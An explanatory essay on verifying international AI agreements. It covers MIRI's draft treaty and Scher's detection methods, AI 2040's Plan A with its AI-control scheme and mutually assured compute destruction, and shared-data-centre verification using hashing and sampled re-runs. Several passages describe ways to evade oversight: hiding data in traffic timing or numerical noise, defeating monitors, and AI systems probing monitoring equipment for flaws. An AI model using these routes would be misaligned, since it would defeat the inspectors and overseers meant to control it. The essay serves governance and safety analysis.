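Scher considers whistleblowing one of the most useful methods against secret projects. A member of the project would contact the inspectors through a secure channel, anonymously if necessary. Governments could pay the informant a reward and offer the informant's family asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

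The chance that somebody reports a secret project rises with the number of people in it. Suppose each member has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 300 members, the chance that nobody reports it that year is 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5 percent. With 20 members, it is about 82 percent. A state would choose loyal people and watch them closely, so a real project of either size would probably stay secret for longer than these figures suggest.

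Checks on the use of AI models would help keep public AI from doing restricted research. A program called a classifier reads each request, the model's answer and any tool use, and flags work that looks forbidden. Many AI companies already use classifiers against other kinds of misuse, and Scher thinks they could extend them to AI research without much trouble. Proving to foreign inspectors that the classifier covers every request would be much harder. Users could also disguise their work, for instance by asking for one part of a chip at a time. An AI running on hidden chips would escape the checks, so inspectors would have to monitor nearly all the relevant chips.

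Inspectors could also review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for methods unknown before the ban. This would stop cheats from using the results of banned research in the largest data centres, though it would not reveal where they had done the research. The same approach should work for hardware, since a chip with an unfamiliar design in a declared data centre would be strong evidence of a violation.

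### Tracing a secret chip-design project

Two of Scher's 28 methods are specific to chips, and he ranks both in the upper half of the measures for declared organisations. To see how well they might work, suppose that an established chip company, with help from its government, secretly tries to design an AI chip twice as efficient as any on the market.

The engineers would need electronic design automation software, which turns a description of a circuit into a detailed layout and simulates how the circuit will behave. Scher names Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA as suppliers. The engineers would also need a process design kit, which is a particular factory's information about what it can make. Scher suggests that the suppliers and factories work with inspectors to restrict these tools to legitimate organisations doing permitted research.

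A new company that asked for the kit for an advanced process would attract attention. The established company would already have the software and the kit for its phone chips, and could use them for the secret project too. Its government could also copy the software onto offline computers. Inspectors checking sales records would therefore be most likely to catch outsiders, who have the least chance of designing a competitive chip. To catch an established company, they would need to see what its engineers were designing, through resident auditors or automated reviews of the engineers' files.

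An order for prototypes would leave clearer evidence. The company would send the complete layout to a factory, which would make masks, the stencils that print the circuit onto silicon. Inspectors could search the layout for large blocks of matrix-multiplying circuits and connections to high-bandwidth memory. But phone chips also contain some circuits for AI, so the company could test part of its design inside a phone chip. It could also test the logic slowly on reprogrammable chips, without ordering anything from a factory. Or it could use an older factory, which inspectors might not be watching because MIRI's draft counts a chip as an AI chip only if it is made with a process at least as advanced as 28 nanometres, a technology well behind today's best. These tests could show that the logic worked, but not how fast or efficient the finished chip would be.

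The company would need a leading factory to find that out and to make the chip in quantity. Even then, the factory time alone might not reveal the project. A standard wafer, the silicon disc on which factories print chips, holds roughly 60 chips the size of an H100, so 10,000 chips would take about 170 wafers, or a few hundred after allowing for faults. A large factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month, so inspectors would have to match every wafer to an approved design. They would have a better chance of noticing the memory, because 10,000 such chips would need tens of thousands of memory stacks, which only a few companies make. They could also take finished chips apart and measure their performance.

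Inspectors would therefore probably detect large-scale production and could detect a full prototype, but they might miss years of design work. A secret design would be valuable even if nobody had made the chip, because its owner could start production as soon as the agreement collapsed. Interviews, employment records and whistleblowers offer the best chance of discovering a project at the design stage, and all work better when many people are involved. If AI systems did most of the design, a team of 20 might replace one of 300. Scher similarly argues that once AI systems can do AI research without human experts, a secret project needs only compute. He considers hidden data centres the hardest problem for verification.

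### Where restricted research begins

A vague boundary would be dangerous because scientists might go to prison for crossing it. MIRI's draft would even allow a government, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb a facility if the government had credible evidence of work towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement, including its research rules.

The drafters have not settled where the boundary should be. One of them told a reader that the team had no good answers about the details of Article VIII and might spend a couple of months working on them. Scher's later paper does not address the question, and no title in MIRI's list of posts up to September 2026 indicates that the team has answered it.

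In the meantime, MIRI would let the Research Controls division define and revise the categories. It compares the division with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which decides what counts as a nuclear secret in the United States. But that agency deals with an existing kind of weapon, whereas the division would have to judge where an idea might lead. Scher acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. The division would also face pressure from companies and governments to keep its definitions narrow.

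The reader suggested that the rules might require a project to name one specific task its AI would perform, or restrict any system that would still work well if other people transferred it to a different field. These tests could help with software but are of little use for chips, because faster matrix multiplication helps with nearly every AI task.

A rule about finished chips would be clearer, because inspectors can measure their speed, memory and power use. An agreement could ban factories from making any AI chip that exceeded fixed limits on these measures. Engineers would then know which products were legal, but the rule would not settle which experiments they could do, particularly when they were developing a manufacturing process for many kinds of chip.

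### The burden on scientists

Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse parts of their agreement, including the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company may build superintelligence and put one to ten people in control of it. They also point out that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research and controls exports of sensitive technology. They suggest narrow legal powers, oversight by several countries and transparency as safeguards.

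This argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon and think that a small group could control it. It does not show that every form of surveillance in the draft is necessary. Much of the surveillance may be unnecessary for chips, since inspectors can monitor a limited number of companies and factories and leave most engineers alone. Scher warns that governments could use some of his 28 methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He favours automated checks that involve a human reviewer only when they find something suspicious.

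American law might not allow the restrictions on publishing and teaching. Since 1946, it has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violated freedom of speech. A similar rule for AI chips would raise the same question in a field with many more researchers and far more commercial work.

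### The value of the lost research

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They consider it necessary here because better algorithms would make the limits on training steadily less effective. Their draft treaty would allow existing AI services and chip production to continue, and they hope the research restrictions can be narrow enough to have a negligible effect outside AI.

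This seems optimistic for chips. Weather forecasters and drug researchers use many of the same chips for simulations, and would also have to wait for better ones. If chips would otherwise have kept getting 1.3 times as efficient each year, a five-year ban would eventually leave data centres using up to 3.7 times as much electricity for the same work (1.3⁵). Treating chip design as controlled research could preserve some of these gains, but it would also mean more improved designs were ready for production if the agreement broke down.

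## AI 2040's Plan A: research in inspected data centres and industrial zones

Plan A would let companies keep improving and making AI chips. It would limit the danger from the extra hardware by putting new data centres, chip factories and robots where a rival state could inspect them and, if the deal collapsed, destroy them. MIRI's draft would instead keep the amount of hardware near its present level.

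The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum credits the scenario to Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. It is a year-by-year story that runs to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on the details. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years. Astral Codex Ten explains that the United States makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat when they have a reason to.

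Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, reports that many readers struggled to tell which parts of Plan A were goals and which were there for realism. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with him, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even if governments adopted it, he thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 percent, which he compares to Russian roulette. He prefers the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He has also changed his mind about the first step, and would now have the United States regulate its own companies before inviting China to match the rules.

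### Bringing the chips under joint control

The deal in the story starts with the supply of new chips. The two governments tell the few companies that design and manufacture AI chips to send them only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check that they comply. Astral Codex Ten calls this the easy part, because all the important companies are in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of them.

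The governments then look for the chips that companies have already sold. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the sales records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. AI 2040 bases its estimate of 98.5 percent on this approach. Once both governments are satisfied with the count, each moves its chips to licensed data centres that the other's auditors can enter. The auditors check that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it.

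Consumer chips stay outside this system at first, but an economic boom might make it easier to hide a large collection of gaming processors. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A has two possible remedies if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. Governments could limit the total and let companies trade permits, or manufacturers could redesign the chips to be useless for training AI.

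The American government might not be able to act as quickly as the story assumes. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts would hear the owners' claims. A formal treaty would also need the Senate's consent. Kokotajlo responds to such doubts by arguing that governments can change course abruptly when they are alarmed. He cites the Trump administration, which went from opposing AI licensing to stopping the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models. That example shows that a government can halt a product quickly, but moving most of an industry's equipment and keeping it under foreign inspection for a decade would be a much larger task.

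### Publishing the research

Plan A divides the licensed data centres into two kinds. Those that serve customers would work much as they do today, and customers would keep their privacy. Those that train new models would publish logs of everything they did, so that anyone could see the design of a model and each step of its training. Plan A calls this total research transparency. Companies would still keep the models' parameters secret. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's parameters over them would take decades.

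Plan A would require scientists to publish almost all of the restricted research that MIRI's draft would forbid them to publish. Kokotajlo expects publication to speed up work on alignment, because many more scientists could study how the leading models came to behave as they do. Publication would also make it harder for a company or a president to train a model to secretly serve them. If every competitor could copy a new method immediately, companies would have less reason to race to find one.

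The obvious objection is that a hidden project could also read the published methods. One of Plan A's authors has roughly estimated how much the project would gain under three policies.

| Policy | Share of AI progress that would reach hidden projects | Share of safety-relevant information that would reach the public |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish all training methods and code | 38% | 90% |
| Selected experts see everything but live in isolation, and release edited reports | 24% | 40% |
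| The isolated experts can send out almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The first figure assumes that half of all progress comes from better algorithms and data, and that two-thirds of this would leak. The other half comes from more training compute. Hidden projects could obtain that half only by stealing finished models, and the figure assumes that a tenth of it would leak (0.5 × 67 + 0.5 × 10 ≈ 38). None of these percentages was measured. By these estimates, full publication would give hidden projects about five times as much help as strict secrecy, but would let the public judge nearly all the safety evidence for itself.

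AI 2040 accepts this in the hope of slowing algorithmic progress. Under Plan A, most of the improvement in AI would come from additional compute, which inspectors can guard. Regulators would limit the use of new algorithms, and companies would no longer profit from keeping methods secret. Losing that profit may slow research less than AI 2040 suggests. Google published the transformer in 2017, and the researchers who built on it were motivated partly by curiosity and ambition, which would still exist under Plan A.

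Kokotajlo acknowledges that publication would also mean the United States giving up its lead in algorithms, and describes this as a concession that could help persuade China to sign. In return, the deal would preserve an American lead in compute. Governments could later destroy data centres, but they could not reverse the publication of an algorithm. In his Forethought essay, Tom Davidson worries that if the deal failed, China would still have the published algorithms and probably the best chip technology as well.

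### What a hidden project could do

Astral Codex Ten reports that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, even though the leading companies in the story are about a year from superintelligence when the deal takes effect. The main reason is a shortage of chips. A member of the Plan A team, commenting on Mowshowitz's survey, estimates that a hidden project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. Inspectors would also monitor how people used the best legal models, so the project would struggle to use them for its research without getting caught.

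The AI Futures Project's fivefold rule gives a similar result. A year's work would take about 11 years with a thirtieth of the compute and five years with a tenth. The margin therefore depends on whether inspectors have missed three times as many chips as they estimate.

It depends even more on the algorithms. If published methods made each chip 1.4 times as useful every year, each chip would be 29 times as useful after ten years (1.4¹⁰), almost enough to make up for the missing chips. The recent rate is about threefold a year, which would make up for them in just over three years. Some new algorithms only help projects with a great deal of compute, so a hidden project would not get the full benefit. Even so, Plan A only works if algorithms improve much more slowly than they do now, which will be harder to ensure as its data centres run more AI systems capable of improving them.

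The team's estimates of the danger vary. The team member who commented on Mowshowitz's survey gives about a 10 percent chance that a hidden project will match top human experts before 2040 without anyone noticing. One author gives around a 20 percent chance that a hidden project will overtake the legal ones or come close enough to force them to speed up. The second estimate covers more ways to fail, which may account for the difference. The team also estimates that a well-run Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute, a third of the share that inspectors would fail to find.

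All these numbers could become irrelevant if somebody suddenly discovered how to build AI that learned as efficiently as a human brain, because a hidden project might then need very few chips. The team member considers this unlikely, because researchers have long thought about brain-like designs without success, but would be more worried by an argument that Plan A greatly increased the effort going into such discoveries. Plan A might do this, because it would run millions and eventually billions of AI systems as capable as top human researchers. Regulators could forbid these systems to look for new designs, but some of the alignment research they are meant to do involves designing new kinds of AI.

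### Raising the ceiling together

From the early 2030s, the two governments would let companies train more capable models up to a shared ceiling, which both countries would raise together. Existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would still train the models and sell access to them worldwide. The ceiling would stop rising in the mid-2030s, at roughly the level of the best human experts in almost every profession, but companies could keep making more copies of their models.

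At that level the plan would rely on AI control, which means people being able to stop a model even if it had bad goals. Models trained by other companies and countries would monitor everything each model did and report anything suspicious to a person. Other teams would try to defeat the monitoring so that engineers could fix the weaknesses they found. Guards would search people leaving the building for storage devices. According to AI 2040, these precautions could contain a system at the level of a human expert, but not a superintelligence. The experts' main job would be to solve alignment, and if they had not solved it by 2040, the pause could continue.

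The governments would decide what to allow by bargaining. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, quotes a passage in which the two presidents argue about a training method that one side considers unsafe. Xi Jinping agrees to ban it if the United States does too, and regulators work out the details. In general, a method becomes illegal everywhere once most countries consider it unsafe, with the views of powerful countries counting for more. The essay objects that this is hardly a deal, because the agreement only reveals what each country is doing and leaves the outcome to threats and pressure.

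This seems a fair description, though not necessarily a fatal criticism. MIRI's fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is much easier to inspect, but it may be badly wrong, and nobody can write rules today for training methods that do not yet exist. Kokotajlo expects the arrangement to resemble the wartime coordination between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials in constant contact, more than a treaty that requires little contact after signing. The risk is that both governments, under commercial pressure, agree to raise the ceiling when they should refuse.

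### Industrial zones and growth limits

Once millions of AI experts can direct robots, economic growth itself could upset the agreement. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 percent a year while China's grows by 100 percent. If the two start at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years ((2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3), and the United States could easily overpower China.

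Plan A would therefore confine AI-assisted industry to special economic zones, which all parties would monitor much as they monitor the data centres. It would also limit growth in robot and compute production to fourfold a year, which Kokotajlo expects to hold economic growth to about one doubling a year. The American limits for 2032 would be 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. The compute limit is about 250 times today's world total, if each of the roughly 20 million existing advanced AI chips counts as one H100.

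Companies would trade permits to stay within the limits. In the story, demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. If 80 million is the total after a year of fourfold growth, 60 million of those robots are new, and their permits are worth $12 trillion, or about $35,000 per American. The government would distribute the permit income to its citizens, and Astral Codex Ten puts the payment at $25,000 per person in 2033. These payments would matter a great deal because only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037.

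The caps would be hard to negotiate because no starting point is obviously fair. Equal limits per person would let China have about four times as many robots as the United States. Limits based on existing numbers would also favour China, which already has far more industrial robots, but similar limits on chips would favour the United States. Negotiators would also have to define "robot" and decide whether it covers a driverless lorry or an automated machine tool.

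The countries could trade, each accepting a smaller share of what the other values more. Mowshowitz notes that the scenario already adjusts the countries' shares of robots, and Kokotajlo says the authors have no strong view on exactly where the bargaining should end. The governments could also leave robots out of the first agreement, because there would be too few at first to rebuild a destroyed chip industry quickly. But waiting would give each country a reason to build as many as possible before the limit took effect.

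### Where chip and biology research would fit

The zones are the part of Plan A closest to a jointly verified laboratory for hardware or biology. AI 2040 describes them as a place for AI-assisted industry in general, not as a system for licensing particular laboratories, so readers have to infer from the wider rules what would happen to a given piece of research.

Davidson says American and Chinese chip factories would move into the zones along with the robots. Engineers would then have to make and test their prototypes while the rival country's inspectors watched. An AI system might design the chips in a data centre elsewhere, and the design could remain private if a customer had ordered the work. Finding secret designs matters less under Plan A than under MIRI's draft, because Plan A permits better chips. Its inspectors need to know how many chips a factory produces and where they go.

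Astral Codex Ten makes the clearest statement about biology, proposing the zones as the answer to the misuse of advanced medical technology. Inspectors in a zone could watch an automated laboratory that made thousands of new molecules a day. But the rule covers research that uses AI, and by the 2030s almost every hospital and university laboratory will probably use it. Moving all of them would put most of the world's biology research in the zones, while moving only large automated sites would let a small team with a good AI adviser work outside. Plan A would need a further rule, based on the organism or the experiment, to decide which laboratories belonged in a zone.

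Plan A would give the public more capable AI than a scheme that kept certain skills out of public models. Anyone in the world could use models up to the shared ceiling, including models with extensive knowledge of chip design and virology. Plan A would rely on the models to refuse dangerous requests, and on companies to keep the parameters secret so that nobody could remove the refusals. Governments would also spend heavily on vaccines and other defences against attacks.

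Kokotajlo admits that his answer to bioterrorism is less satisfying than his other answers. He ranks misuse by terrorists and criminals fifth among the dangers of superintelligence, but makes an exception for biological weapons, because a single attacker with a good enough pathogen could defeat much better-funded defenders. This makes it awkward to promise customers privacy. Inspectors who can recognise AI research in a private data centre could presumably look for work on viruses the same way, but someone would have to decide what they may look for and who may read the results.

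### Mutually assured compute destruction

The compute that builds up under Plan A would be dangerous if the agreement broke down, so AI 2040 proposes ways to make sure it would not survive. American companies would build their new data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival government to keep running. If China caught the United States cheating, it would stop the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China.

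The locations are meant to prevent a war over the buildings. The United States could not defend a data centre in Mongolia against China, so it would have little reason to try. It could destroy the equipment as its staff left, to keep China from capturing it. Each country would also keep as many chips in reserve as it had before the deal, and the other would agree not to threaten them. These measures are intended to return both countries to roughly their starting positions if the deal breaks down.

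Davidson doubts that this would work, first because each side would have to notice a violation very quickly. With so much compute available, an intelligence explosion might be over before inspectors discovered the cheating, or it might be halfway through, and the cheating side could copy its best models to a safe place before losing its data centres. Second, a government with millions of expert AI systems could use them to look for flaws in the monitoring equipment. Davidson proposes that AI systems everywhere should refuse to do this, but he recognises that the engineers who protect the equipment need to look for the same flaws.

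The second difficulty is destroying the data centres in time. A cheating government could secretly disable the shut-off mechanism, disrupt its rival's armed forces and fly in troops to defend the site. Davidson proposes banning each country from keeping any military forces near its own data centres. A third power would make the problem harder. If Europe caught up and put half its data centres within reach of the United States and half within reach of China, the United States could destroy only half of them and would have to trust China to destroy the rest.

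Davidson is most worried that a government could carry out the threat but would decide not to. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back from attacking because the other would strike back. Here the same reasoning would discourage a government from punishing a cheat, because the cheat would destroy that government's data centres in return. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia persuaded the American government to lift controls on exports of its chips, and the lobbying against destroying most of the economy would be far stronger.

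The reserves put China at a further disadvantage. In Plan A, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 percent. If both sides lost everything except their reserves, the United States would go from having less than twice as much compute as China to having about ten times as much. China would therefore weaken its own position by punishing an American violation. Its leaders would still have a reason to act if they were convinced that an intelligence explosion would probably kill everyone. Davidson worries that leaders change, and that even a few days of doubt could be too long.

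He suggests giving the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb the data centres as soon as they detected a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also make a false alarm disastrous. If the system had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be almost 10 percent. A government might reasonably decide that deterring a violation that might never happen doesn't justify that risk.

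Plan A's choice of sites partly solves the second problem, since an army would find it hard to hold a data centre on its enemy's border. It helps much less with the third. A partial response, such as cutting off the messages while officials investigated, would do less damage than destroying the data centre and leave time to correct a mistake. But it would help only if the shut-off mechanism still worked, and a serious cheat would have tried to disable it.

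### Why the authors prefer Plan A to a near-total pause

AI 2040 also describes Plan S, for "shut it all down". All major countries would ban research on new AI, but people could still use existing models and build data centres to run them. AI 2040 forecasts that progress would be at least ten times slower than before. Kokotajlo thinks existing models would still change society about as much over the next twenty years as the internet did, because businesses have barely begun to use them.

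His team prefers Plan A mainly because it does not expect any agreement to last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the main American–Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons survived for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The Plan A team estimates that its own deal has about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. At a constant rate, that is about 7 percent a year, which gives an agreement about a 3 percent chance of lasting fifty years (0.5⁵). Because the deal may not last, the team wants to use the time it provides to solve alignment, and thinks closely watched AI experts could do this much faster than people alone.

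The rate need not be constant. Kokotajlo argues that each year of growth under the deal would give both countries more to lose by breaking it. A pause would offer voters less because it would not produce the income that Plan A distributes. Astral Codex Ten adds that the risk from other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, accumulates while the world waits for AI that could help prevent them, but it still argues for a delay of decades.

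One author estimates a 95 percent chance of a great future if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50 percent if they impose a crude ten-year slowdown with no exceptions for safety research, and 20 percent if they do not slow down. The author is comparing a good version of Plan A with a bad version of a pause, which partly explains why Plan A comes out ahead. A pause that let scientists keep studying existing models safely might do considerably better than 50 percent. The 95 percent is also more optimistic than Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, which does not assume that governments do everything well.

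Other people who take the danger seriously would choose the pause. Mowshowitz thinks the odds are against humanity under any plan, and reports the view that Plan A might be most valuable for building enough support for a shutdown. Kokotajlo does not object to greater caution if it proves possible. He recalls that his team's modelling put the best length for the slowdown close to ten years, but he would extend it if alignment looked difficult and the deal looked stable.

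The choice between Plan A and a pause that stops new chip factories depends heavily on whether mutually assured compute destruction would work. If it worked, a collapse of Plan A would leave the world with roughly the hardware it had before the deal, plus years of alignment research. If it failed, two rivals would be left with thousands of times more compute than before, and the pause would have been safer even if people had learned less during it.

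Some readers have proposed a stricter pause in which governments would also destroy chip factories and the machines that equip them. A member of the Plan A team accepts that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worries about hidden chips. A secret collection of 100,000 chips would give its owner little advantage over Plan A's huge legal data centres, but it could be the most powerful collection left if nearly all other AI chips had been destroyed.

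## How two rival states could both trust one laboratory

Plan A and MIRI's draft both assume that American and Chinese inspectors can check each other's work at declared sites. But a government would refuse inspections that revealed its best algorithms or military plans to its rival, and if it hid too much, the inspectors could not tell whether it was keeping the agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around this problem for data centres. Each state would do its AI work in its own inspected data centre, and a shared data centre on neutral ground would re-run parts of that work to check it. The two states would build and guard the shared site together, but neither could read the other's data there. No states appear to have built such a shared site yet.

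The two states may also distrust the monitoring equipment. If China wanted to check an American data centre, it might fear that a device made in America would report that all was well whatever happened, while the United States might fear that a device made in China would copy its secrets. According to the essay *If you can't trust then verify*, decades of arms-control talks never produced a chip design that both the United States and Russia would trust. Their suspicion was reasonable, since researchers have shown that a factory can alter a chip in ways that a standard inspection would miss.

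### Information barriers

Nuclear arms control has faced the same problem with warheads. Measuring a warhead's radiation can prove that it contains plutonium, but detailed measurements would also help a specialist work out its design. An information barrier is a device that takes these measurements, compares them with criteria both states have agreed on, and shows the inspector only a red or green light. Green might mean that the object contains more than a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium.

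Both states have to trust the information barrier, a device that measures a warhead and shows only whether it passes. The host worries that the device contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspector worries that it will pass an empty box. They can reduce both risks by designing it together from simple parts and making several identical copies. The inspector chooses one copy to use and another to take apart, so a host who has tampered with some of them risks discovery. The host keeps the copy that measured the warhead, in case it has stored secret data. In a project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway built a prototype together, and the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on similar equipment from 1996 to 2002. No treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm that an object is a warhead.

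Inspectors can also protect a site's secrets by checking only what leaves it. For two decades, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory X-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile, without needing to see how the factory worked. Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

In the scheme for data centres, equipment at the boundary records what goes in and out, and a later check gives only a yes or no answer. The equipment has to record while the calculation runs, because a finished calculation, unlike a warhead, may leave nothing to measure.

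### Choosing and building the site

Any country hosting the shared data centre could seize it by force. Even in normal times, the host could control which people and equipment entered, and could monitor signals coming from the building. Harack and colleagues therefore favour putting it in a third country not closely aligned with the United States or China. The two rivals would control the site together, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. With several sites in different countries, no host could win concessions by threatening to shut one down.

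Each state might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the building in case of an attack. A state could abuse this right to stop a check that was about to expose its cheating, so the agreement would probably have to treat an unexplained wipe as a failed check.

A new building would be easier to verify than an old one, which inspectors would have to search from top to bottom. Engineers from both states could compare the new building with its plans as it went up. The IAEA checks the design of nuclear sites, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests similar checks to ensure that a data centre has no hidden room for undeclared chips. Tamper-evident cameras and sensors for heat, sound and movement would then monitor the equipment. The sensors must not be too precise, because readings of a chip's power use taken a thousand times a second can reveal the data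 it is processing. Averages over longer periods do not carry the same risk.

Inspectors would be busiest at the start, then return for random visits and whenever equipment needed replacing. AI chips often fail, and each repair is a chance to smuggle something in. Nobody yet knows how much having an inspector present for every repair would slow a data centre. The states' own data centres would need the same checks as the shared one.

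### Checking the chips

Neither state could fully inspect an advanced AI chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to work with chips that nobody has fully checked, and suggest that states could use both at once.

Nvidia's H100 and some later chips already have a feature called confidential computing. It is meant to stop a machine's owner from reading the data inside, and it produces signed evidence of which program is running. In the shared data centre, both states could read a checking program in advance and then supply secret data to it. But Nvidia did not design the H100's version to withstand a skilled physical attack, so the data centre would still need guards and cameras. China would also have to trust chips designed by an American company.

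The alternative is to put the trusted equipment in the network around the chips. Such equipment can be much simpler than an AI chip, so the two states could make it together in an older factory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a design in which the two states need no processor that both trust. The design relies on optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide the light in a fibre into two identical signals. A splitter has no electronics, which leaves little for either side to tamper with.

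### Recording the work

The record consists of hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from files. Changing one character of a file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file.

In our example, splitters would copy all data entering and leaving the American data centre to a Chinese computer inside the building. That computer would receive sensitive data but could send out only hashes. Its outgoing messages would pass through American equipment, which would calculate the same hashes independently and confirm that the messages contained nothing else. The United States would store the original files for as long as the agreement required. If China later asked about one of them, the United States could not substitute a harmless file, because the substitute's hash would not match the recorded one.

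Someone could still hide a message in the exact timing of the traffic or in unimportant parts of the labels that direct it. A gateway would change the timing and replace those parts of the labels with random numbers, which both states would help generate so that neither could choose them. The gateway is meant to stop the results of a secret calculation from leaving the building over the network, but it would not stop the calculation itself.

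Cankaya and colleagues designed the system for finished models that answer customers' requests, where each answer has a clear beginning and end. Training is harder to check because thousands of chips work on the same calculation for long periods, and repeating part of it could occupy the whole data centre. Newer training methods divide the chips into groups that exchange results only occasionally. *If you can't trust then verify* speculates that this could let inspectors re-run one group's work at a time, provided the calculation gave exactly the same result each time.

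### Re-running a sample

China would choose some of the recorded hashes, at random or because something looked suspicious. The United States would send the original files, the model and the program to the shared site in encrypted form. Computers there would confirm that the files matched the hashes, rerun the calculation and compare the result with the recorded one. They would then apply China's tests for forbidden work. Parts of these tests would stay secret from the United States, which could otherwise design its work to pass them.

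A sample can be enough because the chance of catching a cheat rises quickly with the number of checks. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* records at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of detecting a state that misreported 0.1 percent of its records. This result does not depend on the size of the data centre.

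The size of a data centre does affect how much a cheat could do undetected. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 0.1 percent of the work is as much as 100 chips could do. That would be more than enough for the small experiments that worry Scher, many of which need fewer than eight chips. Eight chips' worth of work is 0.008 percent of the total, and inspectors would need about 37,500 checks that found no false records to be 95 percent sure that cheating was below that level. *If you can't trust then verify* considers a rate of 10,000 checks a day, at which this would take about four days. The calculation assumes that every record represents the same amount of work and that re-running a false record always exposes it.

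That second assumption may fail, because AI calculations do not always repeat exactly. If inspectors accept small differences, a cheat can hide information in them. Harack and colleagues give the example of the last digits of a number, which an inspector might dismiss as noise.

Checks can also come before anyone uses the result. Under one proposal, the data centre would encrypt each new model with two keys, one American and one Chinese. China would release its key only after the model had passed the checks, so the United States would have a strong reason to resolve China's doubts quickly. The United States would also have to accept that China could delay a valuable model by claiming to be unsatisfied.

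### Releasing only the answer

The shared site would send out a signed message stating whether the work had passed, then delete the data. Even yes-or-no answers reveal information, and twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from about a million (2²⁰), so both states would have to approve the kinds of question in advance. A state is unlikely to steal a whole model this way, because ten thousand answers a day would carry about 1.25 kilobytes of information, and a model has hundreds of billions of parameters. The greater risk is to short secrets, such as how much compute a military project used.

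*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how secure processors attached to AI chips could similarly confirm that a training run had met the agreed requirements without revealing its exact size or test scores. If these processors were scarce, states could reserve them for testing the finished model.

Some cases would be too unclear for an automatic test. Harack and colleagues suggest that a human assessor could then examine the data inside the shared site and report only yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from outside. Because assessors, unlike computers, cannot erase what they have read, they might have to accept a ban on working for any government or major AI company for several years. In extreme cases they might live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most situations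 but might be worth it to save an important agreement.

### Prototypes, costs and lead times

By late 2026, engineers were testing parts of such a system on a small scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that records the work of one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and reruns it. Lucid Computing, a startup, is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100s so that a government-funded team can try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Adversarial testing of this kind is more informative, but neither project has had to withstand a determined attack by a foreign state with access to the building.

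The table shows the state of the main parts, with estimates from Harack and colleagues, Cankaya and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

| Part | State in late 2026 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Device that records a data centre's traffic as hashes | Published design, with related work on a pilot rack | A small team of engineers for a few months to build a demonstration device |
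| Confidential computing | On sale in some AI chips | Protection against skilled physical attacks |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Published designs | Less than two years to design and test one version, by a 2024 estimate |
| New monitoring features inside AI chips | Proposals | Several years to design the chips and replace enough old ones |
| Shared neutral data centre | No known example | Construction could start now, but some of the security problems have no publicly known solution |

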